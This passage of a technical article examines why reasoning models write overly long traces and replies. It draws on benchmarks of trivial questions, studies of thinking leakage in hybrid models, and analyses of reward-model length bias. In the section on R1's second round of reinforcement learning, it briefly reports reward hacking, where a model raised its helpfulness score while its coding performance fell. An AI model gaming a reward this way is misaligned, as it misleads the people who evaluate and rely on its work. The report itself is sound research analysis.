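The 70-billion-parameter student gives the best evidence of inheritance, because the table compares it with the chat model it was fine-tuned from. DeepSeek's fine-tuning raised its average response from 54 tokens to 454. The increase can't come from a difference in starting models, or from reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek didn't apply to its students. The extra text didn't improve accuracy, since the chat model already got practically every question right.

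DeepSeek's other two distilled models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, averaged 490 and 455 tokens. All six averages therefore fall within a narrow range, although the models differ widely in size and starting model. One would expect this if the training data largely determined response length. Zhang and colleagues likewise think training methods and data matter more than size.

The averages exclude responses that never ended. These made up about 2.4% of the smallest student's responses, and counting each of them at the 10,000-token limit would raise that student's average to about 720 tokens.

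R1 wrote more overall than any of its students, perhaps because its second round of reinforcement learning lengthened its responses to easy prompts. The gap between R1 and its students also varied with the kind of question. R1 and the 70-billion-parameter student wrote about the same amount when classifying English sentences (529 and 536 tokens), but R1 wrote almost twice as much when following simple English instructions (711 and 379 tokens).

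Overthinking isn't limited to distilled models. Two of Qwen's own 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, averaged 720 and 669 tokens, far more than the R1 student of the same size. Both were trained with reinforcement learning, but Zhang and colleagues list Qwen3-32B as also trained with supervised fine-tuning, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of a verifier.

The s1.1 models are better evidence that long responses spread from hard questions to easy ones, because their training data included none of DeepSeek's traces for everyday requests. They were trained on only 1,000 questions, chosen for their difficulty, and wrote even more than DeepSeek's distilled models. The largest averaged 782 tokens on English classification questions, such as whether "I hate rainy days" expresses a positive or a negative emotion.

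Every s1.1 training example had a trace, and S1-Bench includes no model trained on short traces for the same questions. Some of the increase may come from learning to write traces, rather than from the length of the traces. Simple instructions also raise the averages a lot. The largest s1.1 model used 2,055 tokens on them in English. Zhang and colleagues found that when many answers are acceptable, models often reach a valid one quickly but keep generating alternatives.

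### What went wrong on easy questions

Accuracy on S1-Bench is harder to interpret than length because the benchmark counts a response as wrong if it doesn't properly separate the trace from the final answer. The smallest s1.1 model had 88.6% accuracy, but only 89.0% of its responses were properly formatted, and nearly all of those were correct. Its score is therefore not clear support for Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that long reasoning may make models forget knowledge or follow instructions less well.

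DeepSeek's smallest student formatted 97.6% of its responses properly but got only 81.5% right, probably in part because it started as a maths model. More reasoning can't make up for a fact the model doesn't know. The 7-billion-parameter student, which also started as a maths model, placed the Sydney Opera House in the suburb of Petersham after a trace that began with doubt about whether it was in Sydney.

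The chat models' perfect scores also call for some caution, because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were used to help select the questions and so had to do well. The larger chat models were not used in the selection and still scored almost 100%.

### One equation and three checks

Zhang and colleagues print a trace for the question "What is the value of x if x plus 3 equals 8?" They don't name the model, but the trace opens with "Okay, so I need to figure out", as the 7-billion-parameter student's trace about Sydney does. The word counts below treat each number and symbol as a word.

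| Part of the trace | What it contains | Words (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | Restates the problem, recalls how to isolate x, and subtracts 3 from both sides | 155 |
| First check | Puts 5 back into the equation | 50 |
| Second check | Starts from 8 and takes away 3, which repeats the original subtraction | 50 |
| Third check | Asks whether the problem could have been written differently, and decides not | 35 |
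| Result | States that x is 5 | 8 |

The trace is about 300 words, or roughly 400 tokens, which is a fairly typical length for the R1 students' responses. Almost half of it is rechecking. Only the first check adds much, because it would catch a mistake in the subtraction.

The solving part is also long for such a simple equation. This is common on S1-Bench, where reasoning models used more tokens to reach their first solution than the small chat models used for a whole answer. However, the reasoning models all used about the same number of tokens to reach their first solution, and those that wrote the most did so mainly by adding more solutions.

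That example shows only the trace, but another response, from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, includes the final answer too. The task was to output the number 7 four times without separators, so the right answer is 7777. In its trace, the student used addition and calculated that four sevens make 28. Its final answer explained this method in more than 50 words and ended with "7 + 7 + 7 + 7". The user would see the unnecessary maths as well as wait for the model to generate it.

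### Simple facts and simple maths

A second benchmark, *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025), separates the general questions from the maths. It uses 1,327 general questions from 72 fields and 133 problems from the two easiest levels of MATH. Llama-4-Maverick, a large chat model, wrote the general questions, and the team kept those it answered as expected in all eight further attempts.

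The team's score combines accuracy with length. It averages a model's accuracy over every thinking limit from 0 to 1,000 tokens, treating a response over the limit as wrong. A correct response with $n$ thinking tokens therefore earns

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{n}{1000}\right)$$

and a wrong one earns nothing. A correct answer after 200 tokens of thinking earns 0.8, and one after 1,500 tokens earns 0. Text outside the trace doesn't count, so a chat model can write at any length without losing points.

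| Model | Accuracy | Thinking tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (chat) | 85.1% | 0 | 85.1 |
| R1 student, Llama 8B | 93.2% | 1,307 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 98.1% | 1,588 | 16.3 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 96.6% | 1,926 | 24.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1% | 154 | 83.3 |
| o3 | 97.5% | 235 | 78.6 |

These token counts are much higher than on S1-Bench, mostly because of the maths. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student averaged 1,172 thinking tokens overall but only 562 on the general questions, which is close to its S1-Bench average. The overall averages appear to give the 133 maths problems as much weight as all the general questions, which implies that the student averaged about 1,780 tokens on the maths. Qwen3-8B used 854 on the general questions, so here too a model trained with reinforcement learning wrote more than an R1 student of similar size.

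The Llama student was 8 points more accurate than the chat model, unlike on S1-Bench. Some questions that are trivial for Llama-4-Maverick evidently aren't for a model with 8 billion parameters. The extra thinking was therefore partly useful, and a fixed limit of 1,000 tokens can misclassify useful reasoning as waste.

R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, distilled from DeepSeek's updated R1, used more tokens on average than Qwen3-8B and got fewer questions right, but it scored higher. More of its correct responses must have had short traces, while some very long traces raised its average token count and made that average misleading.

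Aggarwal and colleagues also found that length varied with superficial features of the question. Models thought longer when the answer was a number, even when the question only required recalling a fact. The Qwen3 models used about 42 more tokens for each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question. The team suspects that maths-heavy training teaches models to associate numbers with difficult calculations. This could be one way that habits from maths carry over to ordinary questions, but they didn't test it by changing the training data.

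Long traces can also do harm. In one published example, a model asked to name the singer of "Thank U, Next" mentions Ariana Grande, rejects her, considers several others and settles on Lady Gaga. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) works out the least reasoning a model needs to reach a correct answer. Reasoning beyond that point can be merely verbose, or it can be harmful if the model moves from a right answer to a wrong one. The singer example is still ambiguous, because a model that lists several names may only have guessed the right one.

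### How the teacher's length varies with difficulty

DeepSeek found that R1 writes less on easier competition problems, and Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on simpler material. In their tests, R1 averaged 2,704 tokens on MATH-500, 1,056 on GSM8K and 646 on S1-Bench. R1 therefore seems to vary its length widely but to use at least several hundred tokens even on questions that need almost none.

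The content of the trace also changes with difficulty. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview switch between lines of thought more often on harder MATH-500 problems. Chen and colleagues found that traces for those problems contain fewer complete solutions. Both findings are consistent with a model abandoning attempts on hard problems and repeating finished solutions on easy ones.

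Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1 wrote longer reasoning traces for sentences that people find hard to process, such as those whose beginning suggests the wrong grammatical structure. But it also repeated itself when reasoning about the simple sentences used for comparison. R1 had trouble keeping to a token budget given in the prompt, and the team concluded that it can't control the length of its own reasoning.

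DeepSeek's distilled models inherited the general pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 454 tokens on S1-Bench, 3,593 on MATH-500 and 10,490 on AIME 2024. It wrote less than R1 on S1-Bench's trivial questions but more on MATH-500, although the R1 figure for MATH-500 comes from a different test.

Unanswerable questions don't fit this pattern. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models write two to four times as much when a question leaves out information they need. They often identify the omission early but keep going back over the question and guessing what the user meant, while conventional models reply briefly that something is missing. Selecting traces for correctness may contribute, because if every training question has a reference answer, no trace ends by pointing out that the question can't be answered.

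### Why short examples didn't prevent overthinking

R1's dataset had short reasoning traces for small sums and none for greetings, yet R1 and the models distilled from it still overthink easy questions.

The short examples may have covered too few kinds of easy question. A student could learn to be brief on "1 + 1 = ?" without learning to be brief on a question about minutes and seconds. Testing this would require retraining the student with short traces for many more kinds. DeepSeek's rule for greetings, at least, didn't carry over to S1-Bench, where R1 and its students hardly ever answered without a trace. NVIDIA's Nemotron-49B did so 34% of the time. The prompt format may partly explain these rates, because software can insert the opening think tag, which forces a model to write a trace.

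Alternatively, the traces that DeepSeek wrote for everyday requests may have taught the students to think at length about simple prompts. The s1.1 results suggest that models can overthink without training on such traces, though the traces may still have added to the overthinking in DeepSeek's students.

There is some evidence against another possible explanation, that the models can't tell which questions are easy. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activations of two of DeepSeek's students, using S1-Bench questions as easy examples and AIME questions as hard ones. When they applied it to MATH-500, it labelled 28% of the easiest problems and 91% of the hardest as difficult for the 7-billion-parameter student. The student's activations therefore contain information about difficulty before the trace begins.

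Models also often begin by remarking that a question looks simple. In 18 of the 23 models Zhang and colleagues compared on this point, responses with such a remark were longer than average. This may reflect the type of question rather than the remark making a model doubt itself, because the remarks were most common on reasoning questions, which also tended to get longer responses than other kinds.

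The opening words of a trace could trigger a long one. *Mid-Think* (2026) finds that the reasoning mode of current models depends heavily on the word "Okay" at the start, and that datasets made from reasoning models' outputs are full of such openings. A student model that begins every trace this way might go on to write a long one however simple the question. The trivial-question benchmarks can't test this, because they don't vary the opening.

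Tests on trivial questions can rule out the starting model and later reinforcement learning as explanations for the length of the 70-billion-parameter student's responses, but they can't show which of DeepSeek's samples caused it.

### Newer models

Not all reasoning models produce long traces on trivial questions. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 166 tokens on S1-Bench and o4-mini averaged 130, about three to four times as many as the small chat models but far fewer than R1. GPT-OSS-120B and o3 were similarly brief on the questions from Aggarwal and colleagues. The newest models in both benchmarks' tables date from 2025, so the results don't show how 2026 flagship models handle trivial questions.

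Papers from 2026 report that overthinking continues on harder material. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) finds that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. Chen and colleagues found something similar for R1, with about half of its response on MATH-500 coming after the first correct answer. But the strongest of the five models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, was released in 2025, as R1 was.

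*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six models on competition maths, graduate-level science and programming. Its overthinking score ranged from 41.1% to 74.4% across the models. The average score was higher on MATH-500 (78.8%) than on GPQA's science questions (61.4%). Models seem to overthink most on the questions they find easiest, but even MATH-500 is much harder than a one-line sum.

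## Answer length when thinking is switched off

The benchmarks of trivial questions let models think before answering, so many of the tokens counted were in reasoning traces, which a user can ignore. With thinking off, everything a model writes is part of the reply. If training on long traces makes ordinary chat wordy, the effect should be visible in the length of those replies.

### How one model learns to answer both ways

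The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained hybrid models, whose thinking can be switched on or off, in a stage called Thinking Mode Fusion. Alibaba took a model that already wrote long reasoning traces and fine-tuned it on a mixture of responses with traces and direct responses. The direct responses covered maths and code as well as everyday tasks such as creative writing, role-play and question answering.

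A flag in the prompt sets whether the model responds with a reasoning trace or directly. Some training examples with traces have no flag, so the model thinks by default. Each direct response begins with an empty think block, a pair of think tags with nothing between them. When a user turns thinking off, the software inserts the empty block and the model continues from there.

For a prompt $x$, a trace $r$ and an answer $y$, the same weights $\theta$ therefore have to learn two distributions:

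$$p_\theta(r, y \mid x, \text{thinking on}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_\theta(y \mid x, \text{empty block})$$

Training on reasoning traces changes the weights that also produce direct answers. When thinking is switched off with an empty thinking block, a model can still reason at length in its answer, which researchers call leakage.

Only Qwen3's flagship models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, went through the fusion stage. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the versions with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned both modes from the flagships by distillation. Most published tests use these smaller versions, so any leakage they find could come from either fusion or distillation.

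### Qwen3 on exam questions

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older Alibaba chat model with no thinking mode. The table gives accuracy and average token count.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.9%, 703 | 82.9%, 958 | 92.8%, 4,384 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7%, 1,729 | 24.0%, 4,062 | 63.3%, 11,395 |
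| GPQA | 30.2%, 775 | 47.9%, 1,365 | 59.1%, 7,451 |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote 36% more than the older model on MATH-500 and more than twice as much on AIME. It was also far more accurate, so some of the extra text was probably useful working. The two models are from different generations and differ in many ways besides the reasoning traces in their training data, so this comparison can't establish why Qwen3-8B wrote more.

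Self-questioning was rare with thinking off. Wang and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in responses to MATH-500, and found 646 with thinking off and 83,703 with thinking on. These totals appear to cover ten responses per problem, which would mean about one such word per eight responses with thinking off and about 17 per response with thinking on.

The team also had a language model judge the thinking-off responses of three Qwen3 models, and it labelled 92% to 100% of them as containing implicit reasoning. But that label covers any reasoning outside the think block, including the ordinary worked solution to a maths problem, so the count of reflective words is a better guide to how much of the trace style leaked.

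### The same base model with and without traces

In a controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 80,000 maths examples each. One copy trained only on R1's traces, one only on direct solutions, and one on a mixture of about five traces to every four direct solutions.

On MATH-500 with thinking off, the copy trained only on direct solutions averaged 430 tokens and never used a reflective word. The hybrid copy averaged 2,971 tokens and used about 13 reflective words per response, more than half as many as it used with thinking on. The hybrid copy also got 77% of the problems right, compared with 53% for the direct-only copy.

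This is strong evidence that traces can leak into direct answers, and it matches Mistral's experience of adding traces to a chat model's data. Some of the extra text may have been useful, since the hybrid copy was much more accurate. The hybrid copy also saw fewer than half as many direct solutions, so some of the leakage may come from less training on direct answers. The paper gives two conflicting average lengths for the hybrid copy's answers on AIME 2024 (854 and 5,744 tokens), so the comparison on that test isn't reliable.

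The starting model seems to matter a lot. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead of the base model on 80,000 mixed examples, its answers on MATH-500 averaged only 1,086 tokens with thinking off. Perhaps a model that has already learned to chat is less likely to lose the habit of answering directly than a base model is to never learn it.

### Data choices that reduce leakage

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, varying the amount of data, the share of traces, the order of training, and whether each question came with both kinds of response. The table shows average tokens and accuracy on MATH-500 with thinking off. The original model averaged 609 tokens and scored 75.0%.

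| Change | Examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | 20,000 → 140,000 | 2,214 (60.1%) | 776 (63.9%) |
| Different questions for traces and direct answers | 40,000 | 1,438 (62.1%) | 943 (61.8%) |
| Two traces per direct answer → one trace per two | 80,000 | 1,121 (62.5%) | 761 (66.8%) |
| Traces first, then the mixture | 20,000 | 2,214 (60.1%) | 871 (47.3%) |
| Traces first, then the mixture | 140,000 | 776 (63.9%) | 586 (63.6%) |

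More training data had the largest effect. A student model trained on only 20,000 examples learned to write long traces but only partly learned when not to write them.

Using different questions for the responses with thinking and those without also shortened direct answers. The A.X K2 team deliberately did the opposite, giving each prompt one response of each kind. The result may not generalise, because using different questions made almost no difference when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With 80,000 examples, using different questions also lowered Qwen's accuracy with thinking off from 63% to 56%.

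A larger share of direct answers in the training data reduced the leakage but also lowered accuracy on hard reasoning problems. With thinking on, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 31% with two traces per direct answer to 25% with one trace per two direct answers and 21% with one per four. The paper's description of accuracy as largely unaffected is true of MATH-500 but not of AIME.

Qwen's direct answers were shorter at every dataset size when it was trained on traces first. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning to reason interferes with learning when to reason, so it helps to learn one before the other. They haven't tested this explanation, but the result fits that of Olmo 3, which gave succinct answers after training in a similar order.

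The lower accuracy with 20,000 examples suggests that leaked reasoning can help the model answer correctly. When Qwen was trained on traces first, its direct answers on GPQA shrank from 5,503 tokens to 1,404, but accuracy fell from 39.5% to 26.7%, barely better than guessing among four options.

### Leakage outside the training subject

All the examples in these experiments were maths problems, and the students controlled their length much better on maths than elsewhere. After training on 140,000 mixed examples, Qwen's direct answers on AIME were about as long as the original model's, but on GPQA's science questions they averaged 4,583 tokens, compared with 977 for the original model. So a switch that works on the kind of prompt it was trained with can fail on others. This is a concern for any developer whose direct examples don't cover everyday chat.

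The team's recommended recipe used 140,000 examples and trained on traces first. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and maths questions, its direct answers were 957 tokens long, compared with 2,014 for ordinary mixed training on 80,000 examples. Accuracy was also lower, at 61% compared with 81%.

Wang and colleagues also tried the recipe on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of general questions that invite common misconceptions. Of their tests, this one is the closest to conversation.

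| Model | Original chat model | After the recipe, thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 69.0%, 17 tokens | 56.5%, 736 tokens |
| Llama | 49.5%, 9 tokens | 41.0%, 1,257 tokens |
| Phi | 75.0%, 26 tokens | 67.0%, 159 tokens |

All three models became much longer and less accurate in their responses. The extra text contained very little self-questioning, with 80 reflective words across all of Qwen's responses and none in Llama's or Phi's. A few responses that never stopped could account for much of the increase in average length. The traces also may not be the cause, because the team didn't test a copy trained only on direct maths solutions, which might have learned to write out a solution to everything.

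### Giving each mode its own weights

If leakage comes from sharing weights, separating them should reduce it. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each layer of a model two copies of its feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately after the attention step. One copy is for responses with traces and the other is for direct responses. The flag in the prompt selects a copy for the whole response, and the rest of the model stays shared.

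Researchers trained a version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with separate weights for thinking and direct answers, using 27,000 reasoning traces and 27,000 direct answers. The direct answers came from Qwen's largest hybrid model with thinking off, and the researchers discarded any that were wrong or too long, or that contained reflective words. On AIME 2024 with thinking off, the trained model averaged 4,101 tokens and 0.35 reflective words per response, compared with 8,665 and 6.01 for a model with shared weights. The model with separate weights was also more accurate, at 44.7% compared with 35.3%.

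Shared weights are therefore probably part of the cause, but using separate weights didn't always make answers short. The team's version of Qwen2.5-7B used no reflective words on GPQA and still averaged 3,857 tokens, five times as many as the original chat model. Answers can evidently stay long even without the self-questioning found in reasoning traces.

### Reinforcement learning with thinking off

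Reinforcement learning with thinking off could also lengthen a hybrid model's direct answers, without any new supervised traces. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen3 models this way on maths problems, using a verifier, and tested them on 90 AIME problems.

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's average response grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200 during training. The average number of reflective words per response rose from 1.3 to 13, and accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. With thinking on, the original model scored 74%. The smaller models changed in the same direction, but less.

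To see whether the model was moving towards its own thinking mode, Zhu and colleagues compared its internal activations. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the average difference between the original model's activations with thinking on and off, on the same text, and let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the change that training caused with thinking off. They measured

$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \boldsymbol{\delta}, \mathbf{v} \rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert^2}$$

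which is 0 if training caused no shift towards the thinking mode and 1 if the shift in that direction equals the whole difference between the modes. For Qwen3-8B it reached 0.56.

They then exaggerated the effect of the training by multiplying the change in the weights. At three times the original change, 51% of thinking-off responses contained a closing think tag for a block the model had never opened. The tag usually came about nine tenths of the way through, where it would appear in a response with thinking on. The original model produced no such tags in 1,260 responses.

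So reinforcement learning can make direct answers long and reflective by bringing back a thinking mode the model already has. Qwen3-8B learned that mode partly from larger models' outputs, which makes it harder to separate reinforcement learning from traces as explanations for the long answers.

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and a form of self-distillation, all with thinking off. In nine trained checkpoints that had improved by moving towards the thinking mode, they pushed the activations back to where they had started. This removed 42% to 79% of the accuracy gain and, on average, 64% of the increase in the frequency of reflective words.

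At equal accuracy, supervised fine-tuning moved the Qwen models' activations more than twice as far towards the thinking mode as reinforcement learning did. This suggests that supervised data is more likely than reinforcement learning to bring habits from reasoning traces into direct answers, although the comparison did not measure response length.

### Released chat models on exam questions

Some developers release a separate chat model instead of a single model with a switch for thinking. Wang and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B with thinking off and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a later release with no thinking mode. The table gives average tokens, with reflective words per response in brackets.

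| Test | Hybrid, thinking off | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12,506 (0.17) | 9,932 (2.06) |
| MATH-500 | 1,583 (0.04) | 1,813 (0.36) |
| GPQA | 2,679 (0.05) | 445 (0.14) |
| MMLU-STEM | 484 (0.01) | 296 (0.05) |

The Instruct model wrote nearly 10,000 tokens per competition problem, as much as many reasoning models, and solved 63% of them, compared with 23% for the hybrid. On GPQA it wrote a sixth as much as the hybrid. It seems to reason at length in the visible reply when the problem is hard maths, although its name suggests it would answer directly.

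The hybrid's AIME figure is somewhat uncertain because the earlier paper by the same group gives 4,636 tokens for the same model and test, with similar accuracy. A different limit on response length could explain the gap between the two figures if many responses failed to stop.

Newer models also write a fair amount with thinking off. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B averaged 1,664 tokens on MATH-500 with thinking off and 8,003 reasoning tokens with it on.

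Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, studied what models write before their answer when thinking is off. They asked yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and had a language model judge whether this text contained an explicit reasoning step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote at least one such step in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across six models, explicit reasoning steps were least common on yes/no questions.

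A single equation counts as a step, so this measure doesn't distinguish a helpful line of working from a long ramble. Removing the working also reduced accuracy on open-ended questions. When Lei and colleagues strictly told five models to give only the answer, the share of answer-only responses rose from near zero to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

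### Prompts that call for a brief reply

Exam questions can't show how a model behaves when someone wants a quick fact. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger et al., 2026) tested 76 models on YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Some are unclear messages, such as "help" or a row of dots, where the model should briefly ask for clarification. The rest ask for a single fact or one line of code.

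For each prompt, the team wrote the shortest sufficient reply. If it has $B$ characters and the model's reply has $L$, the excess is

$$\max(0, L - B)$$

The team took the median excess for each of the three kinds of prompt and averaged them, so a lower score is better. It left out traces that the model's provider returned separately, so the figures cover only the text that the user sees.

| Model | Unclear message | Fact | One line of code | Average |
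|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2-0905 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 | 44.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking off | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking on | 224.5 | 50 | 23 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 138 | 136.5 | 517.5 | 264.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 164 | 125.5 | 649 | 312.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | 123.5 | 314 | 207.5 | 215.0 |

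Kimi K2, a Chinese chat model that answers without a separate trace, came second of the 76 models. Qwen3-235B-2507, the July 2025 chat version of Qwen's largest hybrid, added a median of about 20 words to answers that needed only a simple fact, and far more to those that needed only a line of code. The models ran without a system prompt, so they may behave differently in a commercial chat product. The benchmark leaves out advice, explanations and follow-up questions, where it is harder to say how long a reply should be.

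Turning thinking off had no consistent effect on answer length. It made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote longer replies with thinking off, mostly on coding prompts, while Alibaba's Qwen-Plus wrote shorter ones (267 characters, compared with 800 with thinking on). DeepSeek's model may be putting explanations in the reply that would otherwise go in its trace, but that wouldn't explain why its answers to factual questions stayed about the same length.

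A model can reason at length and still decide to answer briefly. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* prints a trace from an updated DeepSeek-R1, which was asked which continent Brazil is on. In about 115 words, the model double-checks the answer, considers mentioning the southern hemisphere, and settles on just "South America". In the study, open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. These counts combine traces and answers and cover only reasoning models, so they aren't evidence that the open models' visible replies are longer.

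### Narrowing down the cause in a released model

Outsiders rarely know what a chat model was trained on, and a YapBench score can't separate the effects of reasoning traces, reinforcement learning without a think tag, and reward models. Some comparisons help separate them.

Models released before R1 can be just as wordy. On YapBench, Llama-3.3-70B had a higher excess length than Qwen3-235B-2507. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older still, averaged 252 excess characters, nearly as many as the Qwen model.

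When YapBench asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek-V3.2 praised the question and wrote more than 350 words, with headings, the story of the drug's development, the 1945 Nobel Prize and a summary. The reply looks much more like the detailed, well-formatted answers that reward models tend to score highly than like a reasoning trace, which would include doubts or attempts at another approach. However, a model could also learn this detailed, formatted style from the final answers that came with its training traces.

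A developer can change the length of replies quickly from one release to the next. GLM-4.5 had the highest excess of all 76 models, at 1,427 characters. GLM-4.6 averaged 931 and GLM-4.7 only 66. Without the training data for each version, nobody outside the company can tell which change caused the drop.

Researchers could test the effect of traces directly by giving YapBench's prompts to Wang and colleagues' hybrid model and to a copy trained on the same direct answers without the traces. Training two more copies with reinforcement learning, one using a verifier and the other a reward model, would show how much length each method adds.

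## What later reinforcement and preference training does to inherited length

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a model further with a verifier, a reward model or both before releasing it. This training can preserve, increase or remove the extra length that the model picked up from its training traces.

### R1's second round of reinforcement learning

After fine-tuning R1 on 800,000 samples, DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning for another 1,700 steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, verifiers supplied the reward for maths, code and logic, while two learned reward models scored general requests, one for helpfulness and one for safety. DeepSeek also rewarded traces for staying in one language, measured as the share of words in that language, so a long trace could score as well as a short one.

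DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. It had V3 judge four times which answer in each pair was better, and kept the pair only if the average difference in score was large enough. To reduce length bias, it also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar across the whole dataset. This rule is looser than Olmo 3's 100-token limit on the length difference within each chat pair, because preferred answers could still be longer for requests for advice, say, and shorter for translations.

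The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. If R1 gives a user the same recipe after 200 tokens of thinking or after 3,000, both responses get the same helpfulness reward. Nothing in the reward that DeepSeek describes penalizes a long trace, and if extra thinking makes the answer slightly better, the response earns a higher reward. The safety model also checked the trace, but only for harmful content.

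Mistral also left the trace out of the reward model's input for Ministral 3. This has the advantage that a reward model biased towards long text can't reward padding in the trace.

Some reinforcement learning algorithms charge for length by accident. PPO, which GRPO simplifies, subtracts a penalty at every token for drifting away from a reference model. For a response of $L$ tokens, the total reward is

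$$R_{\text{total}} = R - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A longer response has more terms in the sum, so it usually pays more. DeepSeek notes that this may keep responses from growing. GRPO, which it used for R1, puts the penalty in the loss instead of the reward, so R1's training probably lacked even this accidental charge.

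DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 steps. It had found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers. In its example run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming competitions fell.

R1's score on ArenaHard rose from 75.6 before the second round to 92.3 after it, having barely changed over the previous two stages. Longer answers could explain part of the rise, but R1 also went from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts for length. Some of the gain may be specific to ArenaHard, since DeepSeek used its prompt format to collect the preference pairs. DeepSeek doesn't report response lengths by stage, so readers can't tell whether the traces or the final answers grew in this round.

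### How a reward model could amplify inherited length

A reward model with a length bias may have a larger effect on a model that already writes some long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of preference training:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The trained model $\pi^*$ multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. So if a long answer and a short one are equally good but the long one gets a bonus, training multiplies the odds of the long one by a fixed factor, assumed to be nine in the table. The last column gives the chance that a group of 16 samples, the number DeepSeek drew per question, contains at least one long answer to reward.

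| Long answers after fine-tuning | Long answers after preference training | Groups with a long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 50% | 81% |
| 50% | 90% | Over 99% |

The first two models differ by 9 percentage points before preference training and by 42 afterwards. If fine-tuning on traces had caused the original difference, the reward model would have greatly amplified a small inherited tendency.

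This argument rests on a formula, not an experiment. In the closest test, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*) trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, against a reward model. Its average reply to Arena-Hard-Auto's open-ended requests doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Qwen3-8B had learned a thinking mode from larger models, so it may have inherited some wordiness that the reward model then amplified. But the experiment had no copy trained without traces, and Yin, Fu and colleagues saw reward models lengthen chat replies even in models that had never been trained on supervised traces. To test for amplification, researchers would need to fine-tune one copy of a model on long traces and another on short ones, then train both against the same reward model.

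The direction of the effect also depends on the reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether five reward models prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones on GSM8K problems. An older DeBERTa-based model chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and only 50% of the time when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. AllenAI's model scored 81% with concise solutions and 56% with verbose ones. Training against a reward model like AllenAI's might shorten the maths working a model has inherited, though a preference for concise maths solutions may not carry over to requests for advice.

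Evidence is also missing for code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, names reward models and GRPO's loss as plausible causes of unnecessarily long programs. It reports no known study that directly measures whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

### Correcting the length bias

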